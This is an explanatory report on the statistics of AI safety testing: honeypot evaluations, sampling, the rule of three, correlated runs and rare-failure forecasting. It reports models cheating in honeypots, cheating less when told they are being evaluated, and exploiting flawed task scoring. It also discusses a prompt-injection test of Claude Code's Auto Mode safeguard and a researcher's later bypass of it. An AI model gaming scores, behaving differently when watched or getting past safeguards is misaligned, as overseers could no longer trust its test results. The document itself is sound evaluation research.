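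A honeypot is a scenario that gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave when no one seems to be watching. For example, a coding agent given a difficult target might find a file containing the expected answers. Google DeepMind's *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, published in May 2026, uses honeypots to test for scheming. Realism is especially important here, because the model may infer that it is in a test if the opportunity looks planted.

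In an informal experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a honeypot, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. A tester who concluded from Fable 5.1 that such hints don't matter would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

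This appears to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that announcing an evaluation made no significant difference. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and peralice's added sentence also hinted at the purpose by mentioning behaviour. peralice calls the work tentative and picked this sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments, so a typical hint would probably have less effect.

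Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, and almost never in most of them. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, and the model exploited them. It would be useful to add a few tasks with accidental flaws to a set of deliberate honeypots, since nobody designed those flaws to look tempting.

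#### Borrowing from real work

Testers can also start from real material and invent only what is missing. Agents pose a particular problem for Deployment Simulation because they run programs, edit files and send messages. An unreleased model that did these things on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a trial with about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues instead had another language model make up the tools' responses.

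The researchers gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A separate model, acting as judge, then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge, so a different judge might still notice something they missed.

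Another option is to build hostile tests from real incidents. OpenAI did this after incidents during internal use led it to pause a model designed for long tasks. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made its behaviour safer in use. By contrast, Anthropic found that training on scenarios similar to its ethical dilemmas improved the test results without improving behaviour elsewhere. One possible reason is that the dilemmas were fictional, whereas OpenAI's tests came from situations its agents had encountered. OpenAI also says such tests should match the length of real tasks, which few invented scenarios do.

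### Sampling each kind and weighting by use

A tester who knows how common each kind of input is can spread the test widely and still estimate the overall failure rate. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The tester measures the failure rate for each kind separately, multiplies it by that kind's share of use, and adds up the results:

overall failure rate = Σ *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the share of real inputs that belong to kind *k*, and *f*ₖ is the model's failure rate on that kind. Suppose there are three kinds:

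| Kind of input | Share of use | Failure rate | Added to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 89% | 0.1% | 0.089 points |
| Long conversations | 10% | 1% | 0.1 points |
| Hostile inputs | 1% | 20% | 0.2 points |

The overall rate is about 0.39%. Hostile inputs make up 1% of use but contribute 0.2 percentage points, more than half of the total.

If the tester runs 1,000 inputs of each kind, about 211 of the 3,000 (7%) will fail. Applying the weights to the same results gives the correct figure of 0.39% on average.

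A random sample of 3,000 real inputs would also give an overall estimate of about 0.39% on average, but it would include only about 30 hostile inputs. The estimated failure rate on hostile inputs would then have a standard error (a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth) of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 1,000 hostile inputs. In this example, the standard error of the overall estimate is about 0.1 points with either method.

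An equal split can make the estimate of the overall failure rate less precise. If everyday requests failed 5% of the time, most failures in use would come from them, and giving them only a third of the test would raise the standard error of the overall rate from 0.39 to 0.61 percentage points. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, a tester should divide the inputs in proportion to *w*ₖ√(*f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ)). With the rates in the table, the test would include about 2,005 everyday requests, 710 long conversations and 285 hostile inputs. This requires rough estimates of the failure rates in advance, which a small trial can provide.

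#### What can go wrong with the weights

The mix of inputs in real use changes, especially once attackers discover a weakness. If hostile inputs rose from 1% to 3% of use, replacing everyday requests, the overall failure rate would double to 0.79%. The tester could calculate this without running new tests if the results for each kind of input were still available.

Measuring a small share is also difficult. Developers have far too many conversations to read, so they would normally use a program to sort them. If the program recognised every hostile input but mislabelled 1% of the others as hostile, it would put the share at 2% instead of 1%. Hostile inputs would then seem to add 0.4 points to the overall rate.

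The inputs within each kind also need to resemble real ones. If the tester's 1,000 hostile inputs came from an expert red team, the 20% failure rate would apply to expert attacks, but most hostile users are not experts. Testers can avoid this problem by drawing inputs of each kind from past conversations, if there are enough such conversations. They can then report red-team results separately, as an estimate of what a skilled attacker could achieve.

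Williams and colleagues suggest using a version of this method to find rarer failures with Deployment Simulation. Testers would choose conversations that are more likely to bring out misbehaviour, then correct the measured failure rates for that selection. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is of a certain kind and the model fails in 1% of those, so the failure occurs once in ten million conversations. A random sample of a million would contain about ten conversations of this kind and have a 90% chance of including no failures. A test of 1,000 conversations of this kind would produce about ten failures.

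To do this, the tester has to suspect that the kind of input matters and find or write a thousand realistic examples. If a kind of input depends on a tool the company hasn't released, nobody can give it a reliable weight. The tester can measure how often the model fails on those inputs, but can't yet tell how much they will add to the failure rate in use.

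## How much does a test that finds no failures prove?

A test that finds no failures shows that a model's failure rate is probably below some limit, but not that it is zero. If the inputs are independent, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of inputs, so passing 300 inputs suggests a failure rate below 1%. Repeated runs and near-copies add less evidence than the same number of independent inputs. However many inputs the model passes, the test sets no limit on its failure rate for kinds of input that the test could not have contained.

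### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of all inputs. It passes one randomly chosen input with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent inputs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean result, a tester can ask how high *p* could be before that result would have been surprising. By convention, a surprising result is one with a chance of 5% or less, so the limit is the value of *p* for which:

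(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of *n* inputs finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Any rate above the bound would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be anywhere from zero up to the bound, so the bound is not an estimate of it. The approximation is good for more than about 30 inputs. For 20 inputs it gives 15%, while the exact answer is 13.9%.

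Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. Regulatory guidance on drug safety calls for the same calculation when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

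*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this calculation to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. If a model responds safely to all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, so it could still respond harmfully to about one such request in 174.

Lowering the bound takes many more passes. It takes 299 to bring the bound to 1%, 2,995 to reach 0.1%, and about 300,000 to reach one in 100,000. OpenAI doesn't expect Deployment Simulation to measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages, and setting a bound at that rate would take about 600,000 passes.

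### What the rule assumes

The calculation multiplies the chance of passing each input, which is correct only if knowing the result on one input doesn't help predict the result on another. A hundred paraphrases of one request don't meet this condition, because a model that handles one safely will probably handle most of the others safely too.

The tester also has to draw the inputs from the population that the claim is about. A random sample of harmful requests in English can put an upper bound on the failure rate for harmful requests in English, but not in Polish. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests from users of a public chatbot site. Requests within the benchmarks had an average embedding similarity of 0.19 to each other, but only about 0.055 to the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks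 resemble what attackers send.

A clean result is also much weaker evidence if the developer has already used the same inputs to repair the model. The rule also covers only failures that the judge recognises. If a judge catches 80% of failures, the bound on the true rate is 3/(0.8*n*), a quarter higher than 3/*n*. Some automated judges miss failures because they mark a response as acceptable when it opens with a warning.

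### Repeated and similar inputs

Survey statisticians have long had a correction for answers that come in similar groups, such as those from members of one household. It gives an effective sample size, the number of independent inputs that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the total number of inputs, *m* is the number in each group, and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. If *r* is 0, results in the same group are no more alike than results in different groups, so every input counts in full. If *r* is 1, all the inputs in a group give the same result, so each group counts as one input.

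#### The Auto Mode test

A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how much *r* can matter. In Auto Mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company commissioned a test from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each ten times. None of the 720 runs succeeded against any of three Claude models in Auto Mode.

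| Correlation between runs of the same scenario | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 79 | 3.8% |
| 1 (repeats add nothing) | 72 | 4.2% |

The highest bound is ten times the lowest, although the test result is the same in every row.

The result can't show which row is right. Estimating *r* requires comparing how much results vary within scenarios with how much they vary between scenarios. When all 720 results are the same, there is no variation to compare, and the data fit every value of *r* equally well.

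A tester can try to estimate *r* from a test that did produce failures. The same attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 runs (5.83%) against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a comparable safeguard switched on. Those successes could have come from 42 different scenarios, which would suggest a low correlation, or from as few as five scenarios where the attack succeeded nearly every time. Anthropic broke the results down by type of task, but not by scenario. Even a full breakdown would give the correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude's might differ.

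Counting scenarios instead of runs avoids the need for *r*. If the 72 scenarios are independent, the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten runs would succeed is probably below 4.2%. The success rate per run can't be higher than that share, so the same bound applies to it.

But the scenarios may not be independent either. If they had consisted of 12 attack techniques with six scenarios each, and the technique alone determined the result, there would have been only 12 independent tests, and the exact bound would be 22%.

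The test met some of the rule's other conditions. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, so the company couldn't have trained its models on them. However, Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the bound applies only to attacks produced in that way. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that an outside researcher later succeeded in 60% to 80% of attempts against Auto Mode with a kind of attack the test had not used.

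#### How large is the correlation in practice?

Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial maintenance, has about 45 variants generated from each underlying rule. The correlation between variants of the same rule was about 0.9, and the whole benchmark had an effective size of only about 130. When the researchers treated each rule as one observation, they found no statistically significant difference within any of the four closest pairs of leading models.

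*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times. Ten ratings were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More repetition would hardly have helped, because repeated ratings cannot be worth more than 1/*r* independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, a million runs of one scenario are worth fewer than two independent runs. None of these three studies measured safety failures, but they cast doubt on the assumption that repeated runs are independent.

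By this formula, if *r* is 0.5, running each of the 72 scenarios a hundred times would raise the effective number of runs from 131 to only 143. Adding another 72 scenarios with ten runs each would double the original 131 to 262. Better still, running 720 independent scenarios once each would give a bound of 0.42% without any assumption about *r*, though someone would have to write ten times as many scenarios.

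#### A rule of thumb, not an exact bound

The formula for effective sample size describes how precisely a test estimates an average. Kaur warns that using its result in the rule of three gives only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between groups. For the Auto Mode test with *r* at 0.5, that model gives a bound of about 1.4% instead of 2.3%.

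The bound depends on how failures are distributed across scenarios as well as on *r*. Suppose most scenarios never fail and a few vulnerable ones fail half the time. The correlation is again about 0.5, but the bound is now about 2.0%. A tester who doesn't know how failures are distributed should report a range, or use the bound based on scenarios alone.

Testers also need to say what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but didn't report how many of them were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that caused a problem, but not how often a user who sent one of those four prompts would have received a harmful response.

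### Would an unsafe model have failed the test?

A test that finds no failures is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would have been less likely to pass it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model still fails on one request in 1,000 or has improved to one in 2,000. The model has a 59% chance of passing 520 independent requests at the higher failure rate and a 77% chance at the lower rate. If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, passing every request raises the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to about 56%.

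The same test can be very informative about more common failures. If the failure rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result favours the safer model by nearly 14 to 1. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Existing benchmarks are large enough to detect failures that occur in about 1% of inputs, but far too small to detect failures that occur once in 10,000 inputs.

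Kaur extends the argument to adaptive red teaming. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the response to the last, has run only one trial. To get a second trial, someone else has to start again without using what the first person learned.

One trial can still provide strong evidence. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. The team would therefore fail to break 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so a failed attempt is nine times as likely if the model is safe. If the team could also break 85% of safe models, a failed attempt would be only 1.5 times as likely if the model is safe. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how much evidence of safety a clean result provides.

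Testers can measure that rate by running the same procedure on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur calls this a positive control and says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results.

The results for other systems partly serve this purpose in the Auto Mode test. The attacks succeeded in 19.03% of runs against GPT-5.6 Sol with no extra safeguard, so they could work. But even with Auto Mode off, they succeeded against the Claude models in only 0.09% of runs on average. A model with that rate would have no failures in 720 independent runs about half the time. The clean result is therefore better evidence that these Claude models resist the attacks than that Auto Mode adds much protection.

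### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Most red-team exercises do find failures, and the developer then wants to know how many kinds remain undiscovered. One method uses the kinds that have appeared only once. If testers have found 50 failures, and ten of them are of kinds that appeared only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 10/50, or 20%:

chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of failures

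The reason is that any failure whose kind does not appear among the other 49 would have revealed a new kind if it had been found last. This is true of exactly ten of the 50 failures.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method, called Good–Turing estimation, while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes in the Second World War (The Fuzzing Book, *When To Stop Fuzzing*). It can be applied to tests that pass as well as tests that fail. If a random sample of 1,000 real conversations contains 40 kinds of request that appear once each, about 4% of future conversations will contain kinds of request missing from the sample. A tester could use that figure to decide whether a test set needs more kinds of input.

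Fifty failures provide only a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an upper limit on the error that holds for any mixture of kinds of failure. At 95% confidence, the limit is 74 percentage points with 50 failures and 7 points with 5,000. Actual errors are usually much smaller, because the limit must hold even for the worst possible mixture.

The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort the failures. If they treat each of the 50 failures as a separate kind, every kind appears once and the estimated chance of a new kind is 100%. If they put all 50 under "harmful content", the estimate is zero.

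A 20% chance of finding a new kind of failure could come from a few fairly common unseen kinds or from thousands of very rare ones. Ecologists use a related formula to estimate the minimum number of species they have missed: the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If the testers had seen ten kinds of failure once and five others twice, the formula would give an estimate of at least about 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 missed kinds.

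A kind of input that has appeared only once or twice may still need more testing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends Good–Turing estimation, which covers missing kinds, to include kinds with too few examples for a reliable result.

#### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology to software testing. It applies them to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme compares each input to an animal caught in a rainforest survey. The animal's species corresponds to what the software does with the input, such as which path it takes through the code. The rare species already found then provide information about those still undiscovered.

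Even when a fuzzer has found no bugs, it is possible to estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals one. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) calls this chance the residual risk, and calls the chance that the next input shows any new behaviour the discovery probability. If an input that reveals a bug would always show a new behaviour, the residual risk can't exceed the discovery probability. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs without finding a bug, and 20 paths have each appeared only once. The discovery probability is about 20 in a million, and the residual risk should be no higher.

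For independent inputs, the rule of three would give a smaller upper bound of 3 in a million. But counting paths also shows whether the search is still finding new behaviour, which helps the tester decide when to stop.

Good–Turing estimation needs more detail than a record of passes and failures. In the Auto Mode test, "pass" appeared 720 times and no outcome appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of seeing anything new would be zero, which is too optimistic. A fuzzer can automatically record the path a program takes, but for a language model, someone has to decide which differences between safe responses count as different behaviours. Even then, a failure may not resemble any of the earlier unusual responses.

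#### Why adaptive searches break the estimate

Good–Turing estimation assumes that every input comes from the same unchanging source. Many fuzzers break this assumption by keeping inputs that produced something new and making variations on them. In Böhme's experiments, which totalled 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) identifies a problem called adaptive bias, in which the chance of finding a particular error increases as the search goes on. A low estimate early in a search may therefore understate what the search will find later. The paper introduces new estimators to correct for this.

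Automated attackers on language models can cause an even larger error. An attacker that has narrowed to one successful technique may produce 50 failures of the same kind. Because no kind of failure has appeared exactly once, the estimated chance of finding a new kind is zero, even though the attacker has only stopped trying other techniques. An attacker trained to seek novelty makes the estimate too high, because it produces many more one-off failures than ordinary use would.

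Testers can estimate the failure rate in real use from a random sample of real inputs, keeping an adaptive attacker's findings separate. They can also run several attackers independently and check how often a new one finds a failure the others missed.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A test normally records each response only as safe or unsafe, which discards information about how likely the input was to cause a failure. One input may have no chance of causing a failure, while another causes one in every 1,000 responses. A tester who runs each input once will probably see no failures, and so will miss the warning that the second input can cause them.

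Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures in a much larger set of inputs. They call the chance that an input produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every input in the test.
2. Take the ten inputs with the highest probabilities.
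3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such inputs are.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest probability in a larger set.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the most dangerous input causes a failure in one response in 1,000 (10^−3), and the tenth most dangerous does so in one in 10,000 (10^−4). The straight line implies that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion, here a quarter, each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 inputs should therefore cause a failure in about 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, of responses, and the worst of 100,000 in about 2%. Yet a single run of the original 1,000 inputs may have produced no failures.

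Jones and colleagues tested the method with automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model instead of sampling responses. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the inputs, instead of just the most dangerous ones, were too low 72% of the time.

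In another experiment, the researchers varied the system instructions and asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Answers to such questions may poorly predict what a model does when it acts freely.

A tenfold error is large for most purposes, but the alternative is often no information at all. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), an earlier study of the same problem, points out that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller, because both will almost certainly produce a result of zero.

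Small chances of failure can also add up across many inputs. If 100,000 inputs each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that the overall risk could be high even when no single input was likely to cause a failure.

Their method assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the test's inputs and that attackers don't adapt. The researchers checked their forecasts only on input sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Since each forecast depends on ten inputs, one unusual input can change it considerably.

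### Sampling many responses to one input

Repeated runs add little to an estimate of the overall failure rate when the correlation is high, but they are the only way to find out whether a particular input sometimes causes a failure. If an input has a probability *p* of causing one, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *N* independent responses is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 1%, ten responses have about a 10% chance of revealing the failure and 64 have a 47% chance.

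Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, tested this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 100 harmful requests from each of four benchmarks. The share of requests that produced at least one unsafe response rose steadily as they sampled more responses. It also rose when they kept the number of responses at 64 and made the model's word choices more random. Both the number and the variety of responses therefore affected what the test found.

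Most extra responses are near-copies of the same refusal. To avoid generating these in full, the researchers developed a method that begins many responses and completes only those that look promising and differ from one another. It found unsafe responses to about as many requests as large-scale random sampling did, using 8% to 29% of the compute.

The varied failures were also more useful for training. After safety training on unsafe responses found by this method, attacks succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% after training on responses from random sampling. But if a company's product uses a fixed randomness setting, its users may encounter failures found at a higher setting much less often.

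The number of responses a test needs depends on the failure rate that matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates for each prompt stabilized after about 20 to 50 responses, and recommends stopping at that point. This can save money when failures are fairly common. But if a prompt produces no failures in 50 responses, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. If a million users send that prompt, even a far lower rate would produce many failures.

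### Inputs the test could not contain

All these methods use the inputs in a test to draw conclusions about other inputs from the same source. Suppose a model fails on every spoken message and on nothing else. A test of a million typed messages would find no failures, and the rule of three would put the failure rate for such messages below about 3 in a million. The failure rate in use would equal the share of messages that people speak, which could be 1% or 90%. Good–Turing estimation wouldn't reveal the problem, because it estimates the chance that the next typed message will be of a new kind.

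Kaur makes the same argument in general mathematical terms. Without an assumption that connects the test's inputs to those in use, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. The assumption may be reasonable, but it has to come from outside the test. It can fail, for example, when misbehaviour depends on a cue missing from the test, like the answer format in the conditional misalignment experiments.

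Some of the missing evidence can come from how the developer made the model, since training data can suggest cues that nobody would otherwise think to test. Studies of a model's internal activity might show whether it handles an untested kind of input the same way as a tested one. Developers can also run trials to measure whether access to the model makes people better at a dangerous task. Kaur lists these studies and trials among the evidence that still lacks a statistical treatment comparable to the one for clean test results, so it is hard to say how much either should change an assessor's confidence.

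Monitoring after release can catch kinds of input that didn't exist during testing. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real inputs, which could warn a developer of a likely failure before it occurs. This works only if the monitoring system detects the behaviour and the developer can respond in time.

When a failure must not happen even once, a developer can restrict what the model can do. A coding agent with no network connection can't send a user's files to an attacker, whatever input it receives. The researcher who got past Auto Mode recommends running such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits their access to the rest of the computer and the internet. Testers then have to check the sandbox, which is conventional software with a specification, instead of trying to anticipate every input. But a sandbox can't stop a chatbot from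 giving a user dangerous advice, because the harm is in the text of the response.

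## How should an assessor judge the variety of a test's inputs?

An assessor should compare a test's inputs with the claim the developer bases on them. Fifty inputs about medicines may support a claim about medicines, but not a claim that a model is safe in general. The assessor needs to know which kinds of input the testers tried, how many of each, and how the model did on each. Test reports often omit these details. Neither the EU's code of practice nor American guidance sets a minimum level of variety, though both contain provisions an assessor can use.

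### Nine questions to ask about a test

| Question | What can go wrong without an answer |
|---|---|
| What claim does the test support? | A developer may call a model "safe" after testing one type of harm. |
| Which inputs does the claim concern? | Readers may apply results from short English chats to agents that work in Polish. |
| Which kinds of input did the testers include, and which did they leave out? | The kind that the model handles worst may be missing. |
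| How did they write or sample the inputs? | Inputs chosen because an old model failed on them will flatter a new one. |
| How many inputs of each kind were there? | A single input can count as coverage of a whole kind. |
| How many were repeats or near-copies? | A thousand paraphrases can look like a thousand separate pieces of evidence. |
| What were the results for each kind, as well as overall? | A low average can hide a high failure rate on one kind. |
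| How many attempts did the attacker get, and could it adapt? | A low success rate may only mean that the attacker stopped early. |
| Did the developer train the model on similar inputs? | Good behaviour may not extend beyond those inputs. |

An assessor starts with the claim because it determines how much the other answers matter. In its work on statistical models, NIST distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from the score it would get on the wider population of similar questions. Testers can report the score on the fixed set exactly, but any conclusion about the wider population depends on how well the questions represent it.

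The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they have excluded. The exclusions are the hardest part to write because testers can list only the omissions they have thought of. An assessor can compare the list with the main ways inputs vary, such as language, technique, conversation length and tools. If a report doesn't mention tools, for example, the assessor can ask whether the model had any.

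Results for each kind are especially useful because they let an assessor recalculate the overall failure rate for a different mix of use.

An assessor should also read some of the inputs. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, tested whether language models steered homebuyers towards different areas according to race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that people had to check the raw data by hand to find faults in the prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. A faulty template can leave the same blank unfilled in hundreds of inputs, so they vary much less than the testers intended.

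A test can still be useful when its report leaves questions about the inputs unanswered, but the claims based on it should be narrower. If a report doesn't name the languages tested and all its examples are in English, an assessor should treat the results as evidence about English only. This gives developers a reason to disclose more, because doing so lets them make broader claims.

### The questions applied to the Auto Mode test

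Anthropic's 2026 report on the Auto Mode test, in which none of 720 prompt injection runs succeeded, answers some of these questions well but barely answers others.

An assessor can tell that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, wrote 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times, and can discount the repeated runs when judging variety. Because the firm withheld the scenarios, Anthropic couldn't have trained its models on them, although it could have trained on similar attacks.

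The largest gap is that Anthropic's breakdown by type of task doesn't show how many attack techniques the scenarios used, so the attacks could all be variations on a few ideas.

The test also limited the attacker, because the ten runs repeated a finished attack instead of revising it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reported a fuller test, which included an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each scenario.

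With these answers, an assessor could accept the claim that three Claude models in Auto Mode resisted the attacks Trajectory Labs had prepared in advance, but not a broader claim about prompt injection in general. The outside researcher who later got past Auto Mode in most attempts used a kind of attack that the test didn't include. If the testers had thought of that technique, a list of what they included and left out might have alerted readers to the gap.

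### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Developers can comply in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin to enforce the law.

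A developer that signs the code makes several commitments that affect the variety of its tests. One is to include open-ended testing in its evaluations "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". A fixed list of prompts alone would not meet that commitment.

The developer must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to describe the tests and how the developer scored them, and include "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can then ask for more samples.

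Five samples are enough to reveal heavy repetition. If 90% of a test's inputs were copies of one request, at least four of the five samples would be copies about 92% of the time. But five samples can't show everything a varied test contains. If a test had ten equally common kinds of input, five samples would include about four of them on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing a kind that makes up 1% of the inputs, the AI Office would need 299 samples.

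The *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to evaluations with external validity, which means that a test's results are a good guide to how a model behaves outside the test. The glossary definition, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, gives "the diversity of the model evaluation environment" as one example of the evidence they may offer. Because this is only an example, and "environment" could refer to tools and settings instead of prompts, a developer could probably meet the commitment without counting the kinds of input in its tests.

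Two other commitments may do more for variety in practice. Testers must be as skilled at drawing out a model's behaviour as the attackers they are concerned about, and they must test the model as it is expected to be used, including with its tools. A developer that sells a coding agent would find it hard to justify testing it only with chat messages.

### Advice from NIST and other bodies

American guidance imposes no duties. NIST released a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The draft encourages testers to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). It also notes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case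 behavior". This wording is permissive, so a developer that publishes only an average has not broken any rule. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) adds that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and discourages claims that go beyond a benchmark's scope.

Both comment letters called for more attention to variation. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service timing out, but failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. They want testers to vary wording and data formats systematically and report how much the results change. NFHA and 17 other organisations asked NIST to recommend reporting results separately for each group that civil rights law protects. They argue that existing benchmarks were not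 designed to detect discrimination in fields such as housing, so even a careful evaluation can miss it.

NIST has since issued other drafts. One describes a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Another provides templates for documenting datasets and models, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. A standard template would be a good place to record the number of inputs of each kind. The newest draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task and is open for comment until 22 February.

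The international network's guidance, also advisory, recommends that evaluators inspect test items by hand where possible and compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample. It cautions that automation can lead testers to favour whatever a machine can score easily. This could reduce the variety of inputs too, since testers may drop a kind of input because its responses are hard to grade.

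For ordinary software, the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4 describes equivalence partitioning and combinatorial testing and explains how to calculate coverage for each. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Its formulas can only be used once someone has defined the classes of input, and defining them is the hardest step when the inputs are ordinary language.

### How current practice compares

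Many benchmarks would do badly on the nine questions. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks and found that 27% used convenience sampling, meaning the researchers took whatever material was easy to obtain. If a researcher collects hateful messages from one internet forum, the test will reflect that forum's slang and favourite targets. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites this figure as a reason for caution about benchmark scores. The review was not limited to safety, so the figures may differ for safety tests alone.

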